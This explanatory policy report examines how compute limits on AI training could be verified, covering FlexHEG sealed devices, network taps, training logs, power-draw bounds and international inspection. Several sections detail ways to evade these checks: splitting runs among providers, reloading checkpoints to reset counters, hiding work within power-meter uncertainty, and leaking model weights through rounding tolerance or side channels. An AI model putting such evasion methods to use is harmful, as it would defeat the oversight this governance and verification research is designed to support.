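The thousands of small circuits that Petrie proposed for enforcing licences could also act as meters, but they would be spread across the chip with no single protective barrier. FlexHEG's sealed processor would instead monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect, but breaking into it would defeat the whole meter. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip.

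None of these designs is ready. Ansari, citing CNAS, expects chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to pass before enough of the new chips are in use.

Rahman and Tajdari describe a smaller change that would make their classifier usable on an owner's chips. Each chip would need protected firmware to read its sensors, a signature on each reading so that the owner couldn't substitute old readings, and secure boot for the monitoring software.

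A regulator could also install its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The owner's software can't forge this signal, but somebody has to protect the probe. They tested only one GPU, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work across a large cluster.

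### Runs split among providers

Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run among cloud companies to stay below a threshold. The name comes from structuring bank deposits, which means splitting them to avoid anti-money-laundering reports. One provider could train the model for a week and save its weights (the parameters), and the next could continue from there. Or several providers could train copies at the same time and combine the results now and then.

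Cloud companies could detect hidden training runs by reporting large jobs to a central body under a consistent customer identifier. Seferis and Fist think this is probably feasible because fewer than ten companies can host a frontier training run. They aim to make a hidden run take at least three years, so that the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

Providers would have to report fairly small jobs to expose a training run split among several of them. A developer needs about 5,300 H100s at 40% utilisation to finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 months. If it split them evenly among ten providers, each would see only 530. The revoked US order's threshold for clusters, about 100,000 H100s, was far too high to cover jobs of that size.

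On-chip meters wouldn't show which chips belonged to the same run, but a regulator could find that out from identity checks and shared reports. If a developer used several front companies, however, the regulator might need evidence from the training itself.

### Training logs and disputed counts

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to obtain such evidence. As Ansari describes it, the chip's firmware would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights during training and compute a hash of each snapshot. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later collect the logs from a sample of chips. The developer would have to provide a training transcript, a record of the data and settings that produced those weights.

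To check the transcript, the verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the recorded training and compares the result with the next snapshot. If the developer had left out part of the run, the result wouldn't match. If the transcript started with partly trained weights, the verifier would also ask where they came from, which could expose a run split among providers.

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 logged segments and the developer has falsified 5% of them. If the verifier reruns 60 randomly chosen segments, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one false one. The reruns would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s. This assumes that rerunning a segment reliably reveals a false record, which current versions of the scheme can't guarantee.

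Much of the licensing and reporting of large training runs doesn't depend on the chips. A regulator could order developers to keep their training snapshots and records, and punish anyone who falsified them. Logging in the chip's firmware would make it harder to fabricate records of a smaller run afterwards or to hide a run entirely.

Transcripts could also help with disputes over what to count. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data for training, even if the developer later discarded the data, unless the data is public. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. A meter would record all of this work as operations, so its reading would be an upper limit. Someone would still have to sort the work that counts from the work that doesn't.

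### Keeping models and data confidential

Developers may not want a regulator or cloud company to see their code, data or weights. Confidential computing could keep these secret, but it is most practical for small jobs, because a confidential virtual machine can include at most eight Nvidia GPUs. A regulator could ask for attested results from a safety test that fits on one server, but the technology would need more development before it could attest to a full training run on tens of thousands of chips.

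The law can also protect secrets. The Commission must keep the information it collects confidential, and an auditor could inspect sensitive records on the developer's premises. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024), Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio argue that on-chip checks should collect only limited facts, such as whether a run exceeded a threshold, and not the training data.

They expect companies to resist such checks anyway. In 2016, Apple fought an FBI demand that it help unlock a suspect's iPhone, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court decided whether Apple had to help.

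### What a perfect meter would miss

Even a perfect count of the operations used to train a model can understate its capabilities, because some of them can come from another model. In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to help train a smaller one. Suppose training the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generating its answers took 2 × 10²⁴ and training the smaller model on them took 3 × 10²⁴. The Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher, so the smaller model's official total would be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold. The developer might never release the teacher, in which case rules that apply only on release wouldn't cover it.

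Fine-tuning also adds capabilities, and Ansari cites an estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 290 H100s could perform in 100 days. The EU counts a developer's own fine-tuning toward the model's training total, but anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and regulators couldn't realistically track everyone who does.

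A model can also perform better if it uses more computation on each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer or trying several solutions. This computation does not count as training, but a meter would still record it. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from answering, because the model generates many answers during training and their scores are used to adjust its weights.

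These gaps are in the rules, so better meters can't close them. Lawmakers could count the compute used to train the teacher model, or base duties on what a model can do. The EU can already designate a model as a systemic risk without relying on the FLOP presumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) instead recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari.

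### Are law and audits enough?

Ansari concludes that existing records, identity checks and workload classification are enough for reporting and licensing rules such as the EU's. The regulator can compare a developer's account with cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity records, and a developer that lied would have to make all of them match its account. It would also have to trust its employees to keep quiet for years, all to evade a law that might require little more than a published safety plan.

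Sceptics can point out that applying today's thresholds still depends mainly on the developer's own figures, and that an auditor might arrive a year after a dangerous run. Companies would be more tempted to cheat if they needed a licence to build their next model. If AI systems took over more of the work, fewer employees would know enough to report any cheating.

For reporting, the case for law and audits is stronger. A licensing authority could also do without special hardware when developers rent their chips, by forbidding cloud companies to supply a large cluster without proof of approval. Clusters that developers own are harder to oversee, so the authority should require protected logs from the chips' existing sensors and make unannounced inspections. If a developer ignored an order to stop, the authority could go to court or have the site's electricity cut off, so it wouldn't need a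 chip that shuts itself down.

A government that expects to introduce strict licensing in the 2030s might still want to fund on-chip meters now because, on the timetable Ansari cites, they would take roughly five to eight years to develop and come into wide use.

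## Could rival states rely on features built into the chips?

Two rival states that limit their AI compute can't search each other's offices, so they have to agree in advance what evidence each will provide. Some of that evidence might come from the chips.

### What each side has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked out what the evidence has to cover. Each state, or the companies in it, would declare which large clusters it owns and what it has used them for. "Large" here means thousands of high-end AI chips, used for several months. The other side then has to establish four things:

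1. The declared uses are accurate. If a state reports that a cluster trained a certain model on certain data, that is what happened.
2. The declared uses comply with the rules. An honest declaration could still describe a forbidden training run, or a model that skipped a required safety test.
3. The declared clusters have no hidden uses, such as a secret run on chips that the state reports as idle.
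4. No hidden clusters exist.

A cheater would try to get past the weakest check. If three of the checks each had a 90% chance of exposing a violation and the fourth had a 20% chance, the cheater would have a 20% chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer should be able to cover all four points by itself, so the agreement could survive the failure of one:

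- Security features in the AI chips would keep signed records of what the chips ran.
- Network taps, which both sides have examined, would copy the data passing between chips so that analysts could compare it with the declarations.
- Analog sensors would measure things like power draw, to see whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Trusted computers would also rerun samples of that work.
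- Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected way to report violations to the other side.
- In interviews, inspectors would question staff and look for stories that don't match.
- National intelligence agencies would spy on the other side's AI projects, as they probably would anyway.

Whistleblowing, interviews and spying need no new technology, and a frontier model involves many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors. But a state could give a secret project to a small, loyal team and watch its members closely, so Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective these methods would be.

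### A state that wants to look honest

The state under inspection owns the chips and decides who enters the building that houses them. It has laboratories that can take a chip apart, and intelligence services that could steal a signing key or recruit an engineer at a supplier. Its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers might all be helping it cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that this rules out the usual ways of gaining assurance, which depend on trusting at least one of these companies.

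A state could plant a weakness at the design stage, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. It could also install a hidden device to join two clusters it had declared as separate, an attack that Petrie and Aarne list as possible.

A state that secretly violates a compute agreement is vulnerable because it wants the other side to keep complying, so it must avoid being caught. It has to limit how many people know and avoid leaving traces, and it can't keep turning inspectors away. Under nuclear agreements, inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and a compute agreement could adopt the same rule.

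### What the chips' own records could prove

Of the six layers, the chips' security features offer the closest view of the computation. In the design that Baker and colleagues outline, the chip would sign a certificate showing which code, data and model produced each result. Secure boot would stop the owner from turning off this signing. Confidential computing would let the other side test a model without seeing its weights, while keeping the test questions hidden from the owner. To deal with hidden clusters, chips could require a licence that the verifier renews only after seeing the certificates.

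Parts of this exist. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on signed records of how a model was trained. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Petrie and Aarne think such software may be secure enough for domestic rules, but probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted access to the hardware.

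Similar features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Chip makers compete on speed and release dates, and adding security can make chips slower and delay their release. Chip makers also can't usually repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so fixing one may mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

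A separate security device avoids some of these problems. Engineers can keep it simple, and if it turns out to be flawed, the owner can replace it and keep the AI chip.

### How FlexHEG would work

FlexHEG is the most developed proposal for such a device. David Dalrymple proposed the idea, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the three reports that describe it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, that Dalrymple originally wanted devices that would enforce agreed rules automatically and never report to anyone. They decided that early versions couldn't be trusted to do this, and expanded the idea to include devices that only provide evidence.

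Baker and colleagues class FlexHEG as a network tap because the device can be separate from the AI chip, although a manufacturer could also build it in. FlexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that checks what the AI chip is doing. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the processor and the chip.

In the strongest design, all data and instructions entering the AI chip, and all results leaving it, must pass through the guarantee processor. This processor can inspect what the chip receives and block it. It also encrypts whatever leaves the case, so nobody can read or alter the data on the way to another sealed chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own.

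The developer would declare each operation as the chip performs it, and the processor would repeat a random sample to see whether the results match. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, which means checking about 0.5% of the work. If the developer falsified 1,000 operations and couldn't predict which ones the processor would choose, the processor would have an over 99% chance of repeating at least one of them.

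The enclosure could have a fine wire mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh would change its electrical properties, which sensors would detect, and a battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. If the device detected an intrusion, it would erase its private keys so that nobody could use them to sign false statements. If the agreement also required the chip to stop working, the device could discharge capacitors through the chip or blow thousands of tiny fuses in it. An experimental option is to burn the chip with a reactive powder.

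Sealing an AI chip is harder than sealing the small security modules that banks use. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or cooling liquid must pass through the case without giving an attacker a way in. The chips also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Technicians can't open a sealed case for repairs without raising suspicion, so each case might need spare chips inside.

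With the device in place, a state could prove quite specific claims without handing over its models:

- A model took less than a certain amount of compute to train.
- All its training data came from datasets that auditors had approved.
- It passed a safety test, or scored below a limit on a test of dangerous abilities.
- Its weights have only ever gone to certain other sealed chips.
- A data centre did no forbidden training, because its permitted work adds up to everything its chips did.

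Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the device can't detect how people use the results. A model that searches for weaknesses in software performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

### Counting a training run across many chips

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. No single chip performs anywhere near that many operations, so the guarantee processors have to count together. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

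1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor starts a log with a new identity number and a count of zero.
2. The processor adds the chip's operations to the log as it works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its entire log.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. If both logs include the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

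The total of a chip's log is then the most computation that could have contributed to the data it holds. With two chips, A and B, the logs might develop like this:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 4 units of work and B performs 3 | A: 4 | B: 3 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 4 | A: 4, B: 3 |
| B performs 1 more unit | A: 4 | A: 4, B: 4 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 4, B: 4 |

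Both logs correctly give a total of 8. If the chips had passed on only a running total, A would have added B's 8 to its own 4 and reached 12, counting its own work twice.

If 29,000 H100s split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally, each would perform about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

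If the agreement only calls for verification, the run could continue past 10²⁶ FLOP, but the device could no longer certify that the model was below the limit. If the agreement calls for enforcement, the device would block any operation that took the total above the limit.

The obvious way to cheat is to save the partly trained model, restart the chips and reload the model as if it were ordinary data. The processors would therefore record a hash of all incoming data. Before a large file could be used, an auditor would have to confirm what it was, or the developer would have to show that it had existed for, say, three months. A developer could still reach 10²⁷ FLOP by chaining ten runs, but the nine waits between them would add 27 months.

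A developer could also train several models just below the limit and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Petrie and colleagues think such a system would perform worse than a single large model, and suggest lowering the limit to account for this workaround.

### Why neither side would trust the device

If an American company designed the device and China installed it in its data centres, China would worry about a backdoor that let the United States read its data or shut down its chips in a crisis. A subtler backdoor could ruin training runs by introducing small errors. The United States would worry that Chinese engineers might open the case and reset the counter, or copy the private key and sign false reports.

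These fears are hard to resolve together because a device that keeps its owner out is also hard for the owner to inspect.

Publishing the device's design would help rival states trust it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third FlexHEG report, suggests building on open-source security chips such as OpenTitan. But experts can miss a weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They propose that both sides design the device together and justify each choice, especially for the enclosure. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software and circuits behave as intended, but they have no comparable method for a physical enclosure.

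The two sides also have to confirm that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose joint supervision of the factory, followed by detailed testing of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a state had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one. With 3,000 the chance would be 95%, but with 100 it would be under 10%. Sampling at this rate could expose the thousands of compromised chips needed to hide a very large training run, but it would probably miss a single chip used to smuggle out a finished model. Inspectors would also have to recognise the backdoor in a device they tested, which would be much easier with a simple processor than with a whole AI chip.

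If the two sides couldn't agree on one processor, each could supply its own. Data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match. Neither side could then use a backdoor in its own processor to falsify a result. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. However, either side could stop the other's chips from working by making its own processor give a different output. A third processor and a majority vote would prevent that, if the two sides could find a third party they both trusted to make it.

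Shared signing keys would address the fear that one state might change the rules later. The device would accept a software update only if enough governments, such as three out of five, had signed it. In an agreement between two states, both would have to sign, so neither could impose a rule on the other, but either could block a security fix. If chips had to install an update every three months to keep working, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, a diplomatic quarrel that held up signing could shut down data centres in both countries.

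It makes sense to start with devices that only verify, because if the agreement broke down, each side would stop receiving certificates from the other but could still use its own chips. Shared keys don't protect against a backdoor in the hardware itself.

Attestation raises a similar problem, because Nvidia ultimately vouches for the certificates on its own chips. For FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every state that supervised production publish its own list of the devices' public keys. Anyone could then compare the lists, and no government would have to rely on a foreign company to say which devices were genuine.

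### Chinese chips and chips already in use

An agreement that relied on Nvidia's security features wouldn't cover chips made by Huawei. Huawei has also worked on confidential computing, according to Baker and colleagues, but the United States would have as little reason to trust Huawei's keys as China has to trust Nvidia's.

FlexHEG suits this situation better because the guarantee processor can work without access to the AI chip's internal design. Petrie and Aarne's preferred version for existing hardware would replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster and can come from a different manufacturer than the AI chip. The same basic design could then work with American and Chinese chips, and neither side would have to reveal how its chips work.

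But a network card doesn't carry the traffic on the fast links within a rack, so in a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, a lot of communication would bypass it. The card could fill in the gaps by reading the chips' memory directly, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to feed it false data. A device that also monitored the fast links would be more reliable, but would probably require the chip maker's help.

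A state with its own chip industry could also make chips without the device. Both sides would have to let inspectors into their chip factories, and either could leave the agreement by starting to produce unrestricted chips again. Aarne and Petrie don't think FlexHEG could prevent this.

To cover the millions of chips already in data centres, Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on manufacturers' records, then recall some of the chips to add the device. They expect the census to find most of the chips because fairly few companies own the great majority. Until owners had fitted the device to the remaining chips, inspectors would have to visit those chips and make sure nobody was assembling them into an undeclared cluster.

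Adding a device to an existing chip is risky because the owner has had the chip for years and could have altered it, and because an added part is easier to disconnect than one inside the silicon. The alternative is to wait for new chips with the device built in. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading chips. The older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too slow for frontier work.

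### How soon the technology could be ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long many of these technologies would take to develop. They and Petrie and Aarne give broadly similar figures, which are informed guesses and not engineering schedules:

| Technology | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
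| Chips that disable themselves if someone tampers with them | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEG added to existing chips, if this proves straightforward | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEG built into new chips, including the time to displace older ones | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of FlexHEG as medium, and think one version for existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years. Baker and colleagues, who give no dates, found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have made substantial progress.

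The estimates also hold only if someone funds the work. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a working system at $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. An early prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, but is far from being a sealed processor that controls everything entering and leaving the chip.

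Even a finished enclosure might not stop a state. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, although nobody has publicly broken any of the four security devices they found on sale with the highest rating under the main US standard for such hardware. They can't say what an attack would cost per device.

Two rivals that wanted an agreement in 2027 couldn't rely mainly on features in or beside the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could read the code running in a data centre while cameras watched for tampering. This would require almost no new hardware, but each state would have to let its rival's inspectors see some of its most valuable secrets. The strongest argument for developing FlexHEG is that it would eventually greatly reduce what inspectors need to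 see.

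## Can compute use be verified from outside the chips?

Rival states may not need to trust each other's AI chips if they can check what goes into and out of them. They could put recording devices on the cables around a group of machines, then repeat a sample of the recorded work on other computers. Each side would still have to trust some equipment, but it could be much simpler than an AI chip, and each side could make its own.

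In Cankaya's system overview, recording would run all the time, and checking could happen months later. The system works only if the machines can't communicate except through the recorded cables.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company uses a cluster to answer customers' questions with an approved AI model. A check would go like this:

1. A network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving the cluster. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
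2. The company gets a copy of the hashes. It recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, to make sure the tap isn't sending anything else.
3. The company keeps the traffic and declares what it was, for instance that certain hashes cover an answer from a certain model.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The company has to bring the matching data to a secure auditing site, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
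5. Computers at the site check the data against the hashes, then run the declared model on the same input to see whether it gives the same output.
6. Other software checks whether the rules allowed the work, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
7. Both sides receive the result, but the verifier never sees the data.

The hashes stop the company from changing the data afterwards. If it can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. A different output in step 5 might only be due to a malfunction, so the two sides would have to investigate. Cankaya leaves open how they would do that.

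### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the tap. Its Secure Gateway Device would sit between a data centre's internal network and the outside world, so all traffic between the two would have to pass through it.

Copying the traffic isn't enough, because features such as a message's exact departure time and the arbitrary numbers that network software puts in its header could hide information from a later check. The gateway would therefore send packets on a fixed schedule and replace the arbitrary numbers with random ones. If either side chose the random numbers, it could use them to send messages of its own, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

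Neither the verifier nor the operator has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which can be as simple as glass fibres fused together, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. A splitter is far easier to inspect than a chip because it has no electronics that could hide a backdoor. If the verifier's processor sent out customer data instead of hashes, the operator would see it.

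Hashes hide the data only if the data is hard to guess. A language model's vocabulary might contain 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard format, the verifier could compute all 200,000 possible hashes and look for a match. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least 10 tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

The operator also has to store the traffic. For 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the paper estimates up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte package.

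In June 2026 the gateway was still a design. Cankaya and colleagues had run a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses network taps to timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat it.

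### Where to repeat the work

The auditing site has to process the operator's secrets on computers the verifier trusts. Cankaya would put the site inside the operator's own data centre and cut it off from outside networks, so confidential data never leaves the building. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each supply a set of computers, and a result could leave only if all three sets agreed.

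The site needs powerful AI chips to rerun a large model quickly, and those chips might themselves contain a backdoor. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted computer give the AI chip the input but not the output that the operator declared. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the output it would need to match.

*Verification for International AI Governance* instead proposes a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides would jointly build, inspect and guard. Confidential computing would protect each side's secrets from the other. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent, and each might keep the right to wipe the machines in an emergency.

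Human assessors could settle cases that software couldn't and report only yes or no. But they would remember what they saw, so one option in the proposal is to ban them from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards.

A few neutral sites would be easier to guard than one in every data centre, but operators would have to send their models and customer data abroad. A state worried about losing its secrets would probably find Cankaya's version easier to accept. Construction of a neutral site could start now, although some of its security problems have no publicly known solution.

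### Why the same computation can give different results

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

AI chips add up many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can slightly change the result. That order depends on the chip model, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). A verifier that doesn't know the order has to accept results that are close but not identical.

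That tolerance leaves room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain unverified, even with a good statistical check. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, this would total 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The figure assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the operator controls every output, but the researchers still consider this by far the largest gap the gateway leaves.

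The tolerance may be avoidable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that language models run repeatedly on Nvidia chips gave identical outputs when the hardware, software and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finished.

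Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. For one of the two main building blocks of a small language model, its results matched those from four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, bit for bit. For the other, more complicated block, it matched all 71 million values tested.

For exact checks, the operator would have to record the chip model, the AI model's weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. The operator wouldn't have to slow the chips down, whereas an earlier method that made results independent of batch size reduced their output by about 20%.

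These tests covered only inference on Nvidia chips. Training software is more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers of leading models already prefer methods that avoid this. Until someone demonstrates exact checks for training, a verifier that reruns part of a training run may have to accept small differences in the results.

Checking a sample of inference takes little compute. Cankaya estimates that repeating 3,200 typical responses a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors, or at least 30 counting the extra work of imitating the chips. If 0.1% of the records were false, the verifier would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

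That chance holds only if false records are scattered at random. The 3,200 responses come from only 50 batches of 64, so if the false records filled whole batches, checking them would catch a false batch only about 5% of the time. For a 95% chance, the verifier would need to check about 3,000 batches, using 60 times as much computing power.

### Work that stays inside the cluster

A tap at the edge of a data centre records only the data that enters or leaves. This makes it hard to take out the results of secret work but doesn't show whether the work happened. If a result was short, even a little unmonitored communication could be enough to send it out.

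Radio signals and power cables could also carry information past the tap. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep these leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to stop them completely. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a page of text would take less than a minute.

Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange huge amounts of data inside the cluster. Cankaya suggests either drawing the monitoring boundary around the whole training cluster or recording random samples of its internal traffic. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters can handle the cluster's high-speed internal links.

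A verifier could also test whether a machine has room for secret work by filling its memory with random data, then asking for random pieces and timing the replies. If the machine still holds all the data, its memory has no space for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Nobody had yet shown that the timing could distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

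### How much computation a power meter can miss

Every operation takes energy, so a power meter might expose secret work that never leaves the cluster. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work the meter could miss. Their measure, β, is the most hidden computation that the readings can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format.

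The verifier knows the total energy but not exactly how much of it the declared work should have used. The energy per operation depends on the data, the voltage and the number format, and a chip's idle power also varies. This gives the following limit:

**hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation**

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

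Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. A declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Idle power varied by about 41 watts, and the least energy-intensive hidden operation used 0.51 picojoules.

Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. If the energy per operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, the uncertainty in power use is 131 × 1.09 ≈ 143 watts. Idle power brings the total to 184 watts, which is enough for 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 picojoules each. The chip's full 16-bit capacity is 312 trillion operations per second, so β is 361 ÷ 312 ≈ 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast.

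This is the worst case, and a real chip may not be able to meet all its conditions at once. But in a test on a second A100, Kimpson and colleagues produced two runs that used the same amount of energy, although one included hidden work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for this setup is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

The verifier can lower the bound if it knows more or makes assumptions about the hidden work. Each row below also includes the conditions above it:

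| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its idle power varied less | 0.059 |

No method is ready for reading the clock speed of a chip the verifier doesn't trust. Without the clock speed, repeating the declared work leaves β at about 1, so a verifier couldn't rely on the lower figures today.

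Even a β of 0.059 could be too high for a large cluster. If the same share held for 100,000 chips, the meter could miss the work of 5,900 chips. The study tested only individual A100s and doesn't give a bound for a whole data centre. It also took its readings from a counter on the chip. An outside meter would also pick up cooling and power supply losses, which would make the result less precise.

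Power meters are more useful for catching large discrepancies between declared and actual use. An idle A100 should draw no more than about 100 watts, so an operator who had declared a chip idle would need to explain a much higher reading. But by the same calculation, the uncertainty in idle power could hide work equal to about 26% of the chip's capacity.

### Outside devices compared with built-in features

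Outside devices and features inside the chips have different strengths:

| | Outside devices | Features inside the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Each side uses its own processors and inspects simple optical parts | Both sides have to trust a complicated chip and its maker |
| Chips already in use | Can monitor them without changing them | Can use existing security features, but new ones usually need new chips |
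| Confidentiality | The operator stores its traffic and reveals samples inside the auditing site | The chip can sign a limited statement about its work |
| Main costs | Taps, storage, auditing sites and constant physical security | Chip design, security testing and replacing older chips |
| Time to deploy | Months for simple devices, probably years for a full system | Several years |

*Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but that a system to verify rules for data centres would take a few years of serious effort. Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has yet priced a complete system with guards and auditing sites.

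For two rivals that want an agreement soon, outside devices are the better place to start. Neither side would have to trust the other's chip makers. The same taps could monitor both Nvidia and Huawei chips, although researchers would have to extend the exact reruns to Huawei chips. The main drawback is that someone has to watch the building all the time. A sealed device such as FlexHEG could eventually reduce that burden. The two sides could also run both kinds of check in parallel.

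### Why rules about research are harder to check

Some proposed agreements would ban certain kinds of AI research as well as limit compute, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build more capable models within the compute limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check such a ban.

A verifier has to count operations to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but enforcing a ban on research into better training methods requires knowing what an experiment is for and whether the method is new. Two experiments might use the same chips for the same time and draw the same power, even though only one tests a banned idea. A ban on all new training would be easier to check, but Scher expects most realistic definitions of banned research to be more complicated.

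Experiments can also be very small. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit. AI systems might also do research by reasoning about ideas and writing code, which would look like ordinary inference.

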